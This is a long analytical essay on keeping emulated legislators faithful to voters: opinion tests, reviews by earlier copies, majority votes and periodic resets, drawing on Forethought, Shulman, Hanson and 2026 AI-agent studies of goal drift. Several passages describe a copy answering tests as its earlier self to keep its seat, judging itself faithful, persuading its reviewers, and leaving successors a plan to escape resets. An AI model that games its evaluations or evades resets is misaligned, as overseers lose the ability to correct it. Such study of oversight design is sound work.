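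Nobody knows how quickly human politicians notice changes in voters' opinions. Walgrave and colleagues measured politicians' knowledge of those opinions at only one point in time, and say that politicians may be better at detecting shifts in opinion than at estimating its level. The copy's rules need two schedules. The survey office should collect new data as often as voters' opinions change appreciably, and the copy should review the data it already has as often as it is likely to forget it.

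Opinion on most questions probably moves slowly enough for a survey every three calendar months. Weekly surveys would mostly measure noise, and the copy would have ten subjective weeks between them to read meaning into random changes. Reviewing the latest results every three subjective months, or about every nine calendar days, would keep them fresh in the copy's memory. After a sudden event, such as a factory closure or a flood, the office could start a survey at once and pause the copy until the answers arrive. Otherwise, a five-day survey would leave the copy guessing for 50 subjective days.

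This arrangement suits a 10x legislator, which would review each survey about ten times before the next one arrived. A 100x official on the same schedule would review the same figures 100 times over 25 subjective years before it learned anything new about its voters.

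## Telling drift from learning, and testing for it

A representative ought to change its mind now and then as it learns more about its district. But the voting record doesn't show whether a vote changed because of good evidence or because the official has spent 25 years among people who disagree with its voters. Rules against drift need some way to tell the two apart.

How much the difference between drift and learning matters depends on what voters want from the office. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), a paper on AI systems that represent people's interests, distinguishes delegates, which mirror the preferences people express, from trustees, which use their own judgement about what serves those people best. If voters want a delegate, any departure from their views is a failure, however good the reasons, and regular surveys are enough to detect it. But most voters probably also want the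 official to use some judgement of its own, at least on questions they have never studied, and then the reasons for a change matter. A workable rule is that the official has learned if its earlier self, given the same evidence, would accept the change, and has drifted otherwise.

### Three signs in one change of mind

Forethought gives three reasons to suspect that new information has shifted an AI system's values, and they apply equally well to an emulation. For example, voters elected the legislator's copy to oppose long prison sentences, but after 25 subjective years on the justice committee, it now votes for them.

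The most obvious sign of drift is a conflict with values that the earlier version stated so clearly that any sensible listener would notice. If the original promised never to support a mandatory minimum sentence and the copy votes for one, it doesn't take an expert to see the conflict. If she said only that she wanted fewer people to suffer from crime or from punishment, the same vote may be consistent with her values, since the copy may have concluded that longer sentences prevent enough violence to justify the suffering they cause. The rules should therefore require candidates to record, before the scan, why they hold their main positions and what evidence would change their minds. If a legislator says at 50 that she would accept longer sentences if they cut reoffending by a fifth, examiners can later check her copy's votes against that condition.

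Another sign of drift is that the official's earlier self, given a short, faithful summary of the official's present thinking, concludes that the official has broken a rule the earlier self never wanted broken. Examiners could start a fresh copy from the day of the scan and tell it why the serving copy changed sides on early release. If they say the serving copy read 3,000 case files and found that early release led to killings nobody had expected, the fresh copy may be surprised and may ask to see the files, but it will probably accept that it could have reached the same view. If they say the serving copy has come to think prisoners' suffering hardly counts, the fresh copy would probably say that the serving copy has gone wrong.

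This test is only as good as the summary, and an official that writes its own summary will make the change sound reasonable. Forethought suggests using limited AI systems to search for accurate summaries that would make the earlier self object. In a legislature, the official's opponents would happily do this work, though the official would need to be able to correct their errors of fact.

The remaining sign of drift is a conclusion that depends on the order in which the copy met the arguments, or on some other feature of the process that the copy itself thinks should not matter. To test for this, examiners could give 20 fresh copies the same two weeks of reading on prison sentences. Ten would begin with victims' testimony, and ten with testimony from prisoners' families. At 10x, the copies would finish in less than a day and a half of calendar time. Suppose nine of the ten that began with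 the victims came to support long sentences, but only three of the ten that began with the families did. Chance alone would produce so large a gap about one time in 50, so the serving copy's conversion would seem to result from which witnesses the committee happened to hear first. The earlier opinion would not necessarily be sounder, because it may also have depended on the order in which the original official met arguments in her youth.

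Two weeks of reading can't reproduce 25 years of it, so someone has to choose the material. Forethought proposes letting some copies say how examiners should brief the others, then having them all compare conclusions. It admits that the result may still be somewhat arbitrary.

The signs of drift and learning can also conflict. Justice Harry Blackmun's final refusal to apply the death penalty looks like drift because it contradicted his earlier view of a judge's job. But the younger Blackmun already abhorred executions and might well have accepted the reason for the refusal, which would suggest learning.

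### How far to trust an older self

These tests let one version of a person judge another, which raises the question of whose judgment should prevail. On a popular view in ethics, people ought to value whatever they would value if they were fully informed and had reflected well. That seems to favour the serving copy, which has studied for decades longer than anyone who questions it.

There are good reasons to doubt this. A version of a person who knew vastly more might want a world in which the present person could see nothing good, and might be unable to explain its appeal. Its greater knowledge would not show whether it had gained insight or become somebody else. Similarly, a novel free of false statements and bad logic might turn most of its altruistic readers into egoists. Afterwards they would say the book had opened their eyes, though beforehand they would have called it brainwashing.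 Evidence can resolve a factual disagreement, but if people's values come only from themselves, no outside fact can settle which judgment is right.

One possible test is whether the same persuader would have succeeded with any message. If a lobbyist is so charming that the copy would have adopted either side of the sentencing debate, its new opinion deserves little respect. But people also come to love whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that manipulation. The test also misses corrupting ideas that, like the novel, work only because of what they contain. Adding more reflection doesn't help either, because whoever checks the official's reasoning may also reason badly and need checking, and there is no natural place to stop.

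So someone has to choose which version has authority, and for an elected office that choice belongs to the voters. They voted for the person as she was on the day of the scan, which is a reason to let the fresh copy object even though it knows less. It is also reasonable to trust a version of oneself that has thought a little longer, and to trust it less as it becomes harder to understand. That favours testing the copy early and often, because after five years of change it can probably still explain itself to its earlier self, but after 35 it may not be able to.

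### Putting the same questions to everyone

The signs help examiners judge a single change of mind that somebody has noticed. To find unnoticed changes, examiners need a routine test. An independent office could write a large bank of questions, keep it sealed, and put the same random selection to the serving copy, a fresh copy, the original and a sample of voters. The fresh copy would first need a short briefing on anything it could not know, such as a hospital closing since the scan. Each comparison between two of these four would then measure something different.

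| Answers compared | What disagreement measures |
|---|---|
| Serving copy and fresh copy | Change during the copy's time in office |
| Original and fresh copy | Change during the original's ordinary life since the scan |
| Serving copy and voters | The official's present distance from the people it represents |
| Fresh copy and voters | The distance between today's voters and the person they elected |

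If the serving copy and the voters have both moved away from the fresh copy in the same direction, the official has changed with its district, and few voters would want it changed back. The examiners should also ask the serving copy what it thinks most voters would answer. When an official is supposed to follow somebody else's judgement, Forethought recommends testing first whether it knows what that judgement would be and then, separately, whether it acts on it. Examiners can score the first test against the survey without arguing about values.

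Examiners can't interpret any of these scores until they know how often a person agrees with herself. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave 1,052 American adults the same questions from a widely used survey of attitudes twice, two weeks apart. People repeated their earlier answer 79.5 percent of the time. Always guessing the sample's most common answer would have matched their answers 59.3 percent of the time. The gap on these questions is only about 20 points, so a copy that agreed with its original 70 percent of the time would have lost nearly half of it, even though 70 percent sounds fairly faithful.

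A politician may be more consistent than the average survey respondent, at least about politics, so the examiners should measure the original's own consistency by asking her the same questions twice around the time of the scan. Testing two fresh copies instead would require letting them live apart for a couple of subjective weeks first, since the same software given the same inputs may produce the same answers.

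The original's opinions also change. In an experiment reported in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people divided a budget among four AI policy priorities before and after a group discussion. Their allocations shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part in the discussion and by 13.9 points when an AI agent spoke for them. Some of that shift is probably the ordinary inconsistency that Park and colleagues measured. Still, measuring a copy against an original who spent the morning arguing about prisons is a different test from measuring it against one who did not, which is another reason to keep the fresh copy in the comparison.

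### Checking the copy on its first day

Examiners should first test the copy before it votes on anything. If the original agrees with herself 85 percent of the time but the new copy agrees with her only 75 percent, the scan or the model has a fault. Without a first-day score, examiners who found the same 75 percent three years later would blame it on the copy's time in office.

Nobody can run this check on an emulation yet, but people have tried it on AI agents that learn a person's views from conversation. Free Systems, a research group that Andrew Hall launched to study AI and politics (Gilson 2026, *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*), ran one such trial with a Stanford class of 30 undergraduates in 2026. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* reports that the students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their answers would be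 used as a test. Each student then trained an agent, mostly by letting it interview them. The agents' votes matched their students' votes 62 percent of the time on average, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tosses.

Two agents matched their students on all ten proposals. One student had told her agent to ask the questions it expected her to find hardest, and the other had made his agent argue with him. But with only ten proposals, any single agent's score could easily be 30 points too high or too low. The average is more reliable, but the account mentions no second vote by the students, so it's unclear how far 62 percent fell short of the students' own consistency.

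The following week, the agents bargained and voted in a simulated legislature that the students could watch but not control. One agent voted against every preference its student had. Another gave up the proposal its student cared about most, and the student suspected that she had taught it her opinions but not how firmly she held them. An official's first-day record should therefore include which positions the official would trade away.

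These agents are simulations, and an emulation that reproduced the brain's causal processes ought to do far better. It also ought to learn as the original does, but that needs a separate test. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports an attempt to replay a 2017 South Korean exercise in which a panel of citizens studied whether to resume building two nuclear reactors and gave their opinions at several stages. The researchers built 498 AI agents from real participants' survey records, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments, and had them debate in groups of six. The agents reproduced neither the panel's opening opinions nor its later changes of mind. To test an emulation, examiners could give the original and the new copy the same briefing on an unfamiliar subject and compare how far, and in which direction, their answers move. This matters because a copy that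 starts with the right opinions but responds to evidence differently will go wrong later.

Someone other than the copy should decide whether it is faithful enough to serve. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform where AI agents debate on behalf of their users, and an agent can decide for itself whether it remembers enough about its user to speak on a topic. That may be acceptable for an online discussion, but a copy that could lose its seat has an interest in judging itself faithful.

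### How many questions, and what counts as failing

Suppose the original and her new copy both score 85 percent when they answer the same questions twice, and two years later the serving copy agrees with the fresh copy 80 percent of the time. To judge whether a five-point fall is real, examiners can divide it by the typical gap that chance would produce:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

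Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two agreement rates, *p* is their average, and *n* is the number of questions behind each rate. By convention, a *z* of about 2 counts as evidence of a real difference, because chance alone produces a gap that large in either direction about one time in 20.

| Questions | *z* for a fall from 85 to 80 percent | Chance that the test detects the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 15% |
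| 300 | 1.6 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 84% |
| 2,000 | 4.2 | 99% |

A test with 100 questions would miss this much drift about six times in seven, and the official could then truthfully announce that her copy had passed. A thousand questions at a minute each take 17 hours, or under two calendar hours for the 10x copy. The original needs 33 hours if she answers everything twice, so the examiners should spread her sessions out. Voters can share the work. If 2,000 of them answer 25 questions each, every question gets 50 answers.

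Very long tests have the opposite problem. With 50,000 questions, a fall of half a point would give a *z* above 2, though no voter would care about it. The rules therefore need a threshold for the size of the change as well as its statistical reliability. Allowing no change at all would fail every copy, since evidence from human lives suggests that the copy will move two or three times as far as the original during the term. The rules could let it move three times as far as she has. If her own consistency is 85 percent and she now matches her scan-day answers 82 percent of the time, she has moved three points, so the copy may move nine, to 76 percent. The multiple is a political choice, and a legislature might reasonably pick two or five.

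Whatever the threshold, the legislature should fix it before anyone sees the answers. Otherwise people will call the change learning or drift depending on whether they like the copy's new opinions. Frequent tests also need a stricter threshold, as repeated voter panels do. With a test every 73 days and a threshold of *z* = 2, an official that had not changed would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one false fall during the term. Raising the threshold to *z* = 3 cuts that to about 3 percent. Some tests would then miss small falls, but real drift tends to last, so later tests would have more chances to find it. A failed test should lead to a closer examination, using the three signs, before anyone considers replacing the official.

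### An official that knows it is being tested

The serving copy remembers roughly what it thought on the day of the scan, so if it wants to keep its seat, it can answer as it would have then. Sealed questions make this harder, because the copy has to guess its old opinion on matters it had never considered, but they don't make it impossible.

Questionnaires also have limits when the subject is honest. Park and colleagues built AI simulations of people from two-hour interviews and survey answers. The simulations matched people's opinions 72.8 percent of the time, within seven points of how often the people matched their own answers. A language model with a good transcript can therefore come close to passing an opinion test, so a similar score from the copy would be weak evidence that its character was intact. When the same people played games for real money, the simulations predicted their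 choices no better than the average choice did. Examiners should watch what the copy does as well as what it says. They could give the serving copy and a fresh copy identical small grant budgets, in real money, and compare how they divide them among local charities.

Forethought also suggests simulating situations that the official might face, with extra tests of high-stakes ones. For an emulation, technicians could save the serving copy overnight, start a second copy from that record, and offer the second copy a bribe in a convincing but fictional committee room. Examiners as capable as the official could look for clues that the scene is fictional and remove them. But an emulation that learned of the practice would have reason to suspect that any strange event, even a real one, was a test. Some situations also last too long to simulate, so an official might behave well in every test and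 badly only in a crisis that lasted for years.

An emulation's operators could also record its neural activity and train software to recognise patterns associated with lying or anger. Forethought points out that such monitoring could reveal a large change in the emulation's goals without exposing the monitors to whatever argument caused it. Nobody knows how well this would work on an emulated brain, and many people would find it a frightening power to give a government.

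Opinion tests can also show whose outlook the copy has adopted. Park and colleagues found that simulations given only people's demographic details agreed with the actual person 61 percent of the time and with a generic simulation, given no information about the person, 75 percent of the time. Examiners could make the same comparison for the copy. If it agrees with its fast-running colleagues 80 percent of the time and with a fresh copy of the same official 70 percent of the time, its loyalties have probably shifted to the group.

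### Majority votes among copies

Another safeguard is to let several copies decide a question and follow the majority. Suppose nine copies judge whether a bill breaks a campaign promise, and each goes wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if five or more err together:

P(wrong majority) = Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(9−*k*), summed over *k* = 5 to 9

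Nine fallible copies voting together make a mistake in about 0.09 percent of decisions, or roughly one in 1,100. Forethought proposes using such votes against drift that is effectively random, with judges whose backgrounds differ slightly.

The calculation fails if the copies err for the same reason. If all nine have drifted alike, the vote corrects nothing and makes the error look like a consensus. Suppose each copy errs 10 percent of the time, but half of those errors come from an influence that misleads all nine at once. The majority is then wrong about 5 percent of the time, more than 50 times as often as when the errors are independent, and adding more copies would not help.

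Copies of one official have the same brain, and in office they would probably have the same colleagues, so they are more likely to drift together than separately. Groups of AI agents already show something similar. *Physics of Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which communities of agents discussed political statements for eight rounds. With three of the four AI models, more communities leaned right at the end than at the start. The share rose from 75 to 96 percent for one model, and from 30 to 37 percent for another that had begun well to the left. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents assigned different political positions drifted towards the underlying model's own leanings as they debated.

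A majority vote is therefore most useful for catching misreadings and slips. Examiners can make the errors more independent by using fresh copies, having different people brief each one, and collecting their votes before they talk. But fresh copies all start with the original's blind spots, so the vote can't show whether her constituents still share her views.

### Review by copies with less experience

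The most direct way to use an earlier self is to make it a supervisor. In Forethought's scheme, systems that have learned a lot answer to versions of themselves that have learned less. For example, a researcher would need approval for each new design from copies that had spent much less time on the subject. Each calendar month, a fresh copy of the legislator could read the serving copy's most important votes, question it about them, and object to any that broke the promises both remember making.

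The reviewer, a fresh copy, may not be able to follow the serving copy's reasoning. By the middle of the third calendar year, the serving copy has 25 years of experience in criminal justice, while the fresh copy knows only what the original knew at 50. When it reviews a technical sentencing formula, it can approve what it doesn't understand or reject whatever looks unfamiliar. Forethought accepts that supervisors with less context cannot judge every action correctly, and gives them the narrower job of preventing catastrophic ones.

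A more experienced reviewer would understand more. Technicians could save the serving copy every five subjective years and have the version from year 20 review the one from year 25. But small changes can add up here too. If each reviewer accepts a three-point change in agreement, eight reviews over 40 years could let through a 24-point change. The version from the day of the scan should also keep reviewing, at least on promises plain enough for it to judge.

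Reviewers can also be persuaded. A fresh copy that reads the 3,000 case files may come to support long sentences for the same reasons as the serving copy. That is what should happen if the reasons are good, but it would look the same if the files had been chosen to mislead. The serving copy is an unusually dangerous advocate because it remembers being the reviewer and knows which arguments used to persuade it. Forethought recognises that testers may drift when they see the same information as the official they are testing, and suggests that even a few who remain unaffected should raise the alarm if they suspect a problem. Some reviewers should therefore see only the votes, others a summary written by opponents, and others the full file. If only those who read the full file approve, the examiners will know to look at the file, but they will still have to decide whether it taught those reviewers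 something or corrupted them.

Forethought also describes a more drastic defence against drift, which is to keep officials away from any argument that tends to change them. A secretive regime might do this. In an elected legislature, it would mean hiding evidence from officials whose job is to weigh it, and they would learn nothing during their terms.

A reviewer that can be confused or persuaded should not be able to overrule an elected official. It could instead be allowed to publish its objection and delay a vote for a calendar week, to give human voters, a few of the original's old allies and the original herself time to read both sides. The serving copy would otherwise have 70 subjective days that week to prepare its reply, so the rules should pause it once it has stated its case.

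## Resetting the official to a saved copy

If a test shows that the legislator's copy has changed more than the rules allow, technicians can stop it and start a fresh copy from the record saved on the day of the scan. The fresh copy will hold the views that voters chose but know nothing of what its predecessor learned in office. The rules could also order resets on a fixed schedule, which would limit even drift that examiners had missed. Either way, the legislature has to decide how much experience to give up to keep the official's character.

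### Where the idea comes from

Shulman first presents resets as a way to get more work out of emulations. People work much better at some hours than at others, so an employer could save an emulation at its best moment, start a copy from that save for each short job, and delete the copy afterward. If a job needed preparation, the employer would let one copy learn the material, save it, and start the working copies from the new save. Shulman uses the same method to keep the copies loyal in the army and bureaucracy he describes.

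Shulman also describes using resets to protect secrets. Emulated inspectors from rival states could monitor a treaty on each other's territory and be reset regularly to their saved states, so that nobody could use what they had learned to plan an attack. Similarly, a legislator could examine secret spending by having a fresh copy read the file, give its verdict and stop.

In an extreme version of this idea, posed online as a thought experiment, an emulated scientist of exceptional ethics and ability runs at very high speed to make the world safe, and returns to its starting state every subjective hour. It can leave its successor only text, in a virtual book or library. Critics pointed out that the book would grow with every cycle, so each successor would spend more of its hour reading, until it had no time left to work. A longer interval would fix this but give each copy more time to change.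 A copy might even come to dislike resets and leave its successors a plan to escape them. One participant guessed that a subjective week would be safe enough. Another suggested resetting a small community of scholars together, since a scientist working alone has nobody to correct its mistakes.

In the scheme that Shulman co-wrote, Forethought proposes resetting systems selectively, because constantly resetting all of them would make an institution incompetent. Workers whose tasks need little background return often to a state that examiners have tested thoroughly. This also makes testing easier, because examiners need to check only how a copy behaves over a short stretch. Workers who need long experience keep it, under supervision. For a novel or high-stakes decision, the institution starts a fresh copy and tells it only what it needs to know.

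In the legislator's office, one-day copies could answer routine letters, and fresh copies could cast the most important votes. If a fresh copy studied for two subjective weeks before each of 20 votes in a term, the 20 copies would live 280 days in total, about 2 percent of the serving copy's 40 years. The serving copy would still bring its expertise to everything else. But somebody would have to choose which votes were important, and the serving copy would lose the letters, which are one of its few regular contacts with the district.

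### What Hanson thinks a reset loses

Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias, 2011). He thinks Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that any number of copies could share with almost no effort, and he doubts that values can be separated so easily from the rest of a large mind. When parts of a system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work.

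A reset avoids part of this objection. Technicians don't need to find the values, because restoring the whole mind restores them too. But it also erases everything else that has changed since the save. If 25 years on the justice committee have changed both what the copy knows about reoffending and how much it cares about prisoners, a reset removes both changes, and the only way to keep the knowledge is to write it down first.

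Hanson also objects that an organisation of brief copies of one version would innovate much less. Copies that work on different tasks adapt to them, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. The version that does best on average may be much worse at each task than the best specialist. He argues that evolution has already adapted human minds to loyal teams, so pushing them further towards uniform loyalty would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. He accepts that copies of one intensively trained worker would be natural for a narrow range of tasks, and that they would find it somewhat easier to agree.

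Neither Hanson nor Shulman had data on emulations, but Hanson's objection seems stronger against Shulman's army and bureaucracy than against a single legislative seat. The other legislators come from different originals, so keeping one member's character constant doesn't make the chamber uniform. The legislator could also get advice from long-serving specialists who have no vote, though their drift would need monitoring too.

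### How often to reset

An emulated legislator needs a working life between the two extremes in Robin Hanson's forecast. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he describes most emulations as copies that last only a few hours, while the others may have useful careers of perhaps a subjective century. Hanson says the short-lived copies cut costs by a factor of two or three but give up the chance to learn from their work.

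Suppose a fresh copy needs two subjective months to learn the chamber's rules, the current bills and the people it will deal with. The share of service lost is this learning time divided by the time between resets. Resetting every subjective year loses about 17 percent of the copy's service, while resetting every five years loses about 3 percent but lets the copy drift for five years at a time instead of one. The table gives other intervals for the 10x legislator. Its last column shows distance as a percentage of the typical gap between two strangers, calculated from the set-point model with a yearly correlation of .98.

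| Subjective time between resets | Calendar time between resets | Copies in a four-year term | Service lost to learning | Distance from the saved copy just before a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 days | 160 | 67% | 7% |
| 1 year | 5 weeks | 40 | 17% | 14% |
| 2 years | 10 weeks | 20 | 8% | 20% |
| 5 years | 6 months | 8 | 3% | 31% |
| 10 years | 1 year | 4 | 2% | 43% |
| No resets | 4 years | 1 | Under 1% | 74% |

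A simple formula shows how the two costs trade off. If the official becomes less valuable to its voters by a constant share *d* for each subjective year since its last reset, and learning takes *L* years, then

total loss = *L* / *I* + *d* × *I* / 2

where *I* is the interval, and the loss is smallest when

*I* = √(2*L* / *d*)

With two months' learning and a *d* of 5 percent, the best interval is about 2.6 subjective years, or just over three calendar months. The total loss is then 13 percent, compared with 19 percent for resets every subjective year and 16 percent for resets every five. Nobody has measured *d*, but because the interval depends on its square root, an estimate four times too high only halves the interval. A wrong estimate of the learning time may do more harm. If a legislator needs a full subjective year to become useful, yearly resets leave no time for useful service.

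Short intervals between resets also interrupt work that runs on calendar time. If the official were reset every subjective year, a bill that takes a calendar year to pass would go through ten copies, and a constituent who wrote in March and again in May would hear from two different ones. The officials and lobbyists negotiating with these copies would remember all of them. An emulated lobbyist could try a different argument on each fresh copy, and after ten copies it would know which one worked.

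At 1,000x, a reset every subjective year would happen about every nine hours, and a four-year term would use 4,000 copies. No human could check each hand-over. If Hanson is right that minds grow too inflexible for work within a few subjective centuries, the office would have to replace its occupant anyway, and each fresh copy would at least have the mind of a 50-year-old. If a budget of running hours kept the 10x legislator's whole term to five and a half subjective years, a single reset at mid-term would be plenty, and the legislature might reasonably do without one.

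### Which copy to restore

The best record to reset to is the one from the day of the scan, because voters chose that person. But it goes out of date. By the third calendar year, a fresh copy has to learn that the hospital has closed, which laws have passed and who now leads each party. Resetting also brings back opinions that the district has abandoned. Suppose support for the dam fell from 60 to 40 percent and the serving copy changed its mind too. After a reset, the legislator favours the dam again and has to be persuaded a second time. The damage could be much worse over a longer period. An office that kept resetting to a Robert Byrd saved in 1964 would have got an opponent of the Civil Rights Act every time.

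Technicians could instead train a fresh copy once and save it again, as Shulman suggests for skilled jobs. If later copies started with the two months' training and needed only two weeks to catch up on recent events, a yearly reset would take up about 4 percent of the official's service instead of 17. But training can change opinions as well as add knowledge. Forethought suggests experimenting to find the smallest change to a trusted system that gives it a particular skill. Hanson expects employers of emulations to want trainees whose results vary widely, so that they can copy the best one. The office could train 20 copies with different teachers and reading lists, which would take six calendar days if they ran side by side. It could then keep one that had learned the job and still answered the examiners' questions much as the untrained copy did. The best score out of 20 will probably be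 partly luck, so examiners should test that copy again with new questions.

If technicians train each year's version from the previous year's, the saved copy will drift. After 40 subjective years with two months of training in each, it would carry nearly seven years of experience that no voter had approved. Each new version should therefore start from the unaltered scan record.

A new scan of the original would produce a copy who remembered living among the voters since the election, including the closing of the hospital and the arguments about the dam. But if the first scan destroys the brain, a second is impossible. Even with a harmless method, a new scan would replace the person voters elected with the person she has since become, and it would let the original steer the office by changing her mind and asking for another scan. New scans, if the rules allow them, should take place at elections,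 where voters can approve the result. Voters who re-elect an emulated representative also need to know whether they are choosing the copy that has served, the one saved four years earlier, or a new one.

### What the hand-over notes should carry

The fresh copy relies on notes to learn what has happened since its record was made. A small experiment with human programmers shows how hard it is to write good ones. Between September and November 2018, each player spent ten minutes on a problem, then passed the code and notes to somebody who hadn't seen any of the earlier work. According to *solving math problems by relay*, players solved some problems this way, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading took the whole ten minutes.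 This player made the most progress when the notes described a task they could do without understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

The legislator's copy should do better, since it has months to read and will understand its predecessor's shorthand. But each reset adds to what the next copy must read. If a new copy needed a week to read the record of each earlier subjective year, the last of 40 yearly copies would spend 39 weeks reading, or three-quarters of its year of service. Someone therefore has to shorten the record, and repeated shortening distorts it.

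*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tracked AI agents' notes through several rounds of rewriting. In later rounds, the notes more often misstated when an event had happened, or whether it was planned, uncertain or already done. In one case, a woman's plan to open an academy became a statement that she was building it. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so the study can't show that rewriting alone caused the trend. When other models answered questions from a distorted note instead of a correct one, their failure rates rose by 84 to 93 percentage points.

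In a legislator's office, the same kind of error could turn "I am considering the dam" into "I support the dam" and then into "I promised to vote for the dam". To prevent this, clerks should keep every original document and write each summary from the originals, never from the previous summary. They should date each entry and note whether the official had considered, promised or done the thing.

Accurate information can still do harm. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gave AI agents stored personal details irrelevant to the task, in a test designed to bring out the worst effects, and the details shifted professional decisions in every model tested. The legislator's notes should therefore record what it promised a colleague but not whether it liked him. This loses something, because much of politics depends on knowing whom to trust. The notes should also list every meeting with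 a lobbyist and the arguments the lobbyist used, so that a fresh copy can see which arguments earlier copies have already heard.

### Whether copies should overlap

Technicians could start the fresh copy before they stop the old one. If the two overlapped for two subjective months, the fresh copy could learn the job while its predecessor kept serving. A yearly reset would then not interrupt service, but it would need about 17 percent more computing power, and each copy would run for 14 subjective months instead of 12. At 10x speed the overlap would last six calendar days, and only one copy should hold the vote during that time.

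The fresh copy could also ask its predecessor questions to fill gaps in the notes. But conversation would probably pass on drift more effectively than any document, because the predecessor knows which arguments once persuaded it. If the office limited the predecessor to written answers on matters of fact and published them, it would keep most of the benefit.

Two copies could also overlap permanently, each serving a year, with their resets six months apart so that one always had at least six months' experience. But each newly reset copy would learn the office's outlook from the other, so the pair could drift for decades even though neither ran for more than a year. Forethought notes that copies of one person can also come into conflict, because human goals are partly about oneself and each copy may pursue its own happiness.

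The legislator's emulated staff pose the same problem in a more ordinary form, since a fresh copy will soon pick up the habits and outlook of advisers who have served for 30 years. Hanson expects many emulated teams to start and end together. Resetting the staff along with the legislator would prevent them from passing on the old outlook, but the notes would then be the office's only memory.

### How drift comes back through the notes

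AI agents already work in a similar way. An agent built on a language model starts each session with no memory of the last one, and often reads notes that an earlier session left for it. Several experiments in 2026 tested what else such notes and records pass on.

Alex Imas, Jeremy Nguyen and Andrew Hall ran 3,680 sessions with three models for *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (2026). Each agent summarised a technical document in a team of four workers. Half had their work accepted quickly, while the other half had to revise it five or six times as a manager rejected adequate work without saying what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's politeness and the threat of replacement. The agents then answered questions about politics on a seven-point scale. Those that did the repetitive work expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system, by about 2 to 5 percent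 of the scale. Pay and politeness made no large difference.

In a smaller, more preliminary follow-up, agents wrote a short note for a future instance of themselves that would work in a different setting. New agents read the notes and did the easy version of the job. Those that received notes from overworked agents still expressed more radical views on average. The notes rarely mentioned politics and mostly described working conditions. In one, the agent urged its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice". Deleting every political opinion from such notes would not have removed the cause of the shift.

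Agents also keep drifted habits when software shortens their records. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 long working sessions donated by users, mostly from software projects. Asked for its favourite programming language, a model in a new conversation may say that it has no preferences, while the same model deep in a working session may name Python. When a session grew too long, the software replaced its earlier part with a summary, which happened 169 times. After a summary, the models' manner changed by an average of only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 3, so summarising neither reset the drift nor made it worse. A short reminder of the intended behaviour restored the original manner. The study did not measure values, and the AI systems that judged the answers disagreed about the size of the drift.

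Ding and colleagues also found that the drift was already present at their first measurement and didn't grow afterwards. Many Supreme Court justices began to fluctuate soon after their first term, which suggests that human officials may also change early. If the emulated legislator took on the outlook of its office within a few months, yearly resets would restore the original for only part of each year.

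A successor can also pick up drift from the record of its predecessor's actions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models manage a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages pressed them to favour companies with low emissions. All but the oldest model kept to the goal for 30 steps. But when the newer models had to continue from a record in which the oldest one had already drifted, many drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. More explicit instructions helped some models, and the size of the effect differed greatly between the investment fund and another version set in an emergency room.

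In a variant where the goal changed partway through, most models recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the unsuitable shares their predecessor had bought. A fresh copy of a legislator could easily do the same, voting on new bills as the original would while leaving its predecessor's deals and appointments in place. The notes should therefore list those deals and appointments separately, and the fresh copy should have to confirm or cancel each one.

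Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, measured how much drift survives a partial reset. He or she changed an agent's description of itself from careful to decisive, let it build up memories, then restored the original description but kept the memories. The agent's decisiveness score had risen from 2.0 to 7.0, and the reset lowered it only to 5.4, so about two-thirds of the increase remained. The test covered only five tasks and one family of models.

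A simple calculation shows what such a leak would do over many resets. Suppose every copy drifts by the same amount in the same direction while it serves, and the notes pass on a share *h* of the distance it has reached. The distance of the *n*th copy from the saved record, at the end of its service, is

distance = *d* × (1 − *h*^*n*) / (1 − *h*)

where *d* is now the distance one copy drifts by itself. The table shows the result at the end of the 10x legislator's term, measured in years' worth of drift.

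| Share of drift that the notes pass on | Yearly resets | Five-yearly resets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 |
| Half | 2 | 10 |
| Two-thirds | 3 | 14 |
| Nine-tenths | 10 | 28 |
| All | 40 | 40 |

Even notes that lose a fair amount of information would leave the legislator much closer to its original than 40 years without a reset would. Frequent resets lose this advantage if each hand-over makes the copy rethink who it is. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 agents a fixed description of their character and a second one that they could edit whenever the program prompted them to reflect. Five agents rewrote their descriptions at the setting that prompted reflection most readily, two at the middle setting and one at the least ready setting. These were single short runs with one model, and they measured what agents wrote about themselves, not how they behaved. Still, the legislator's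 notes don't need a passage on what sort of politician it has become, because the saved copy already supplies the character.

The AI experiments are better evidence about notes than about officials. A language model doesn't change between sessions, so everything an agent has picked up reaches its successor as text, and that text strongly influences the successor. An emulated legislator would read the notes with 50 years of memories, and might recognise its predecessor's grievances as grievances. But it would probably also trust the writer more than it would trust anyone else. The models also differed widely, so none of the figures above should be used to set a rule for human minds. The finding that a plain account of events can convey an outlook without stating an opinion probably does apply to human minds, because human readers respond to such accounts too.

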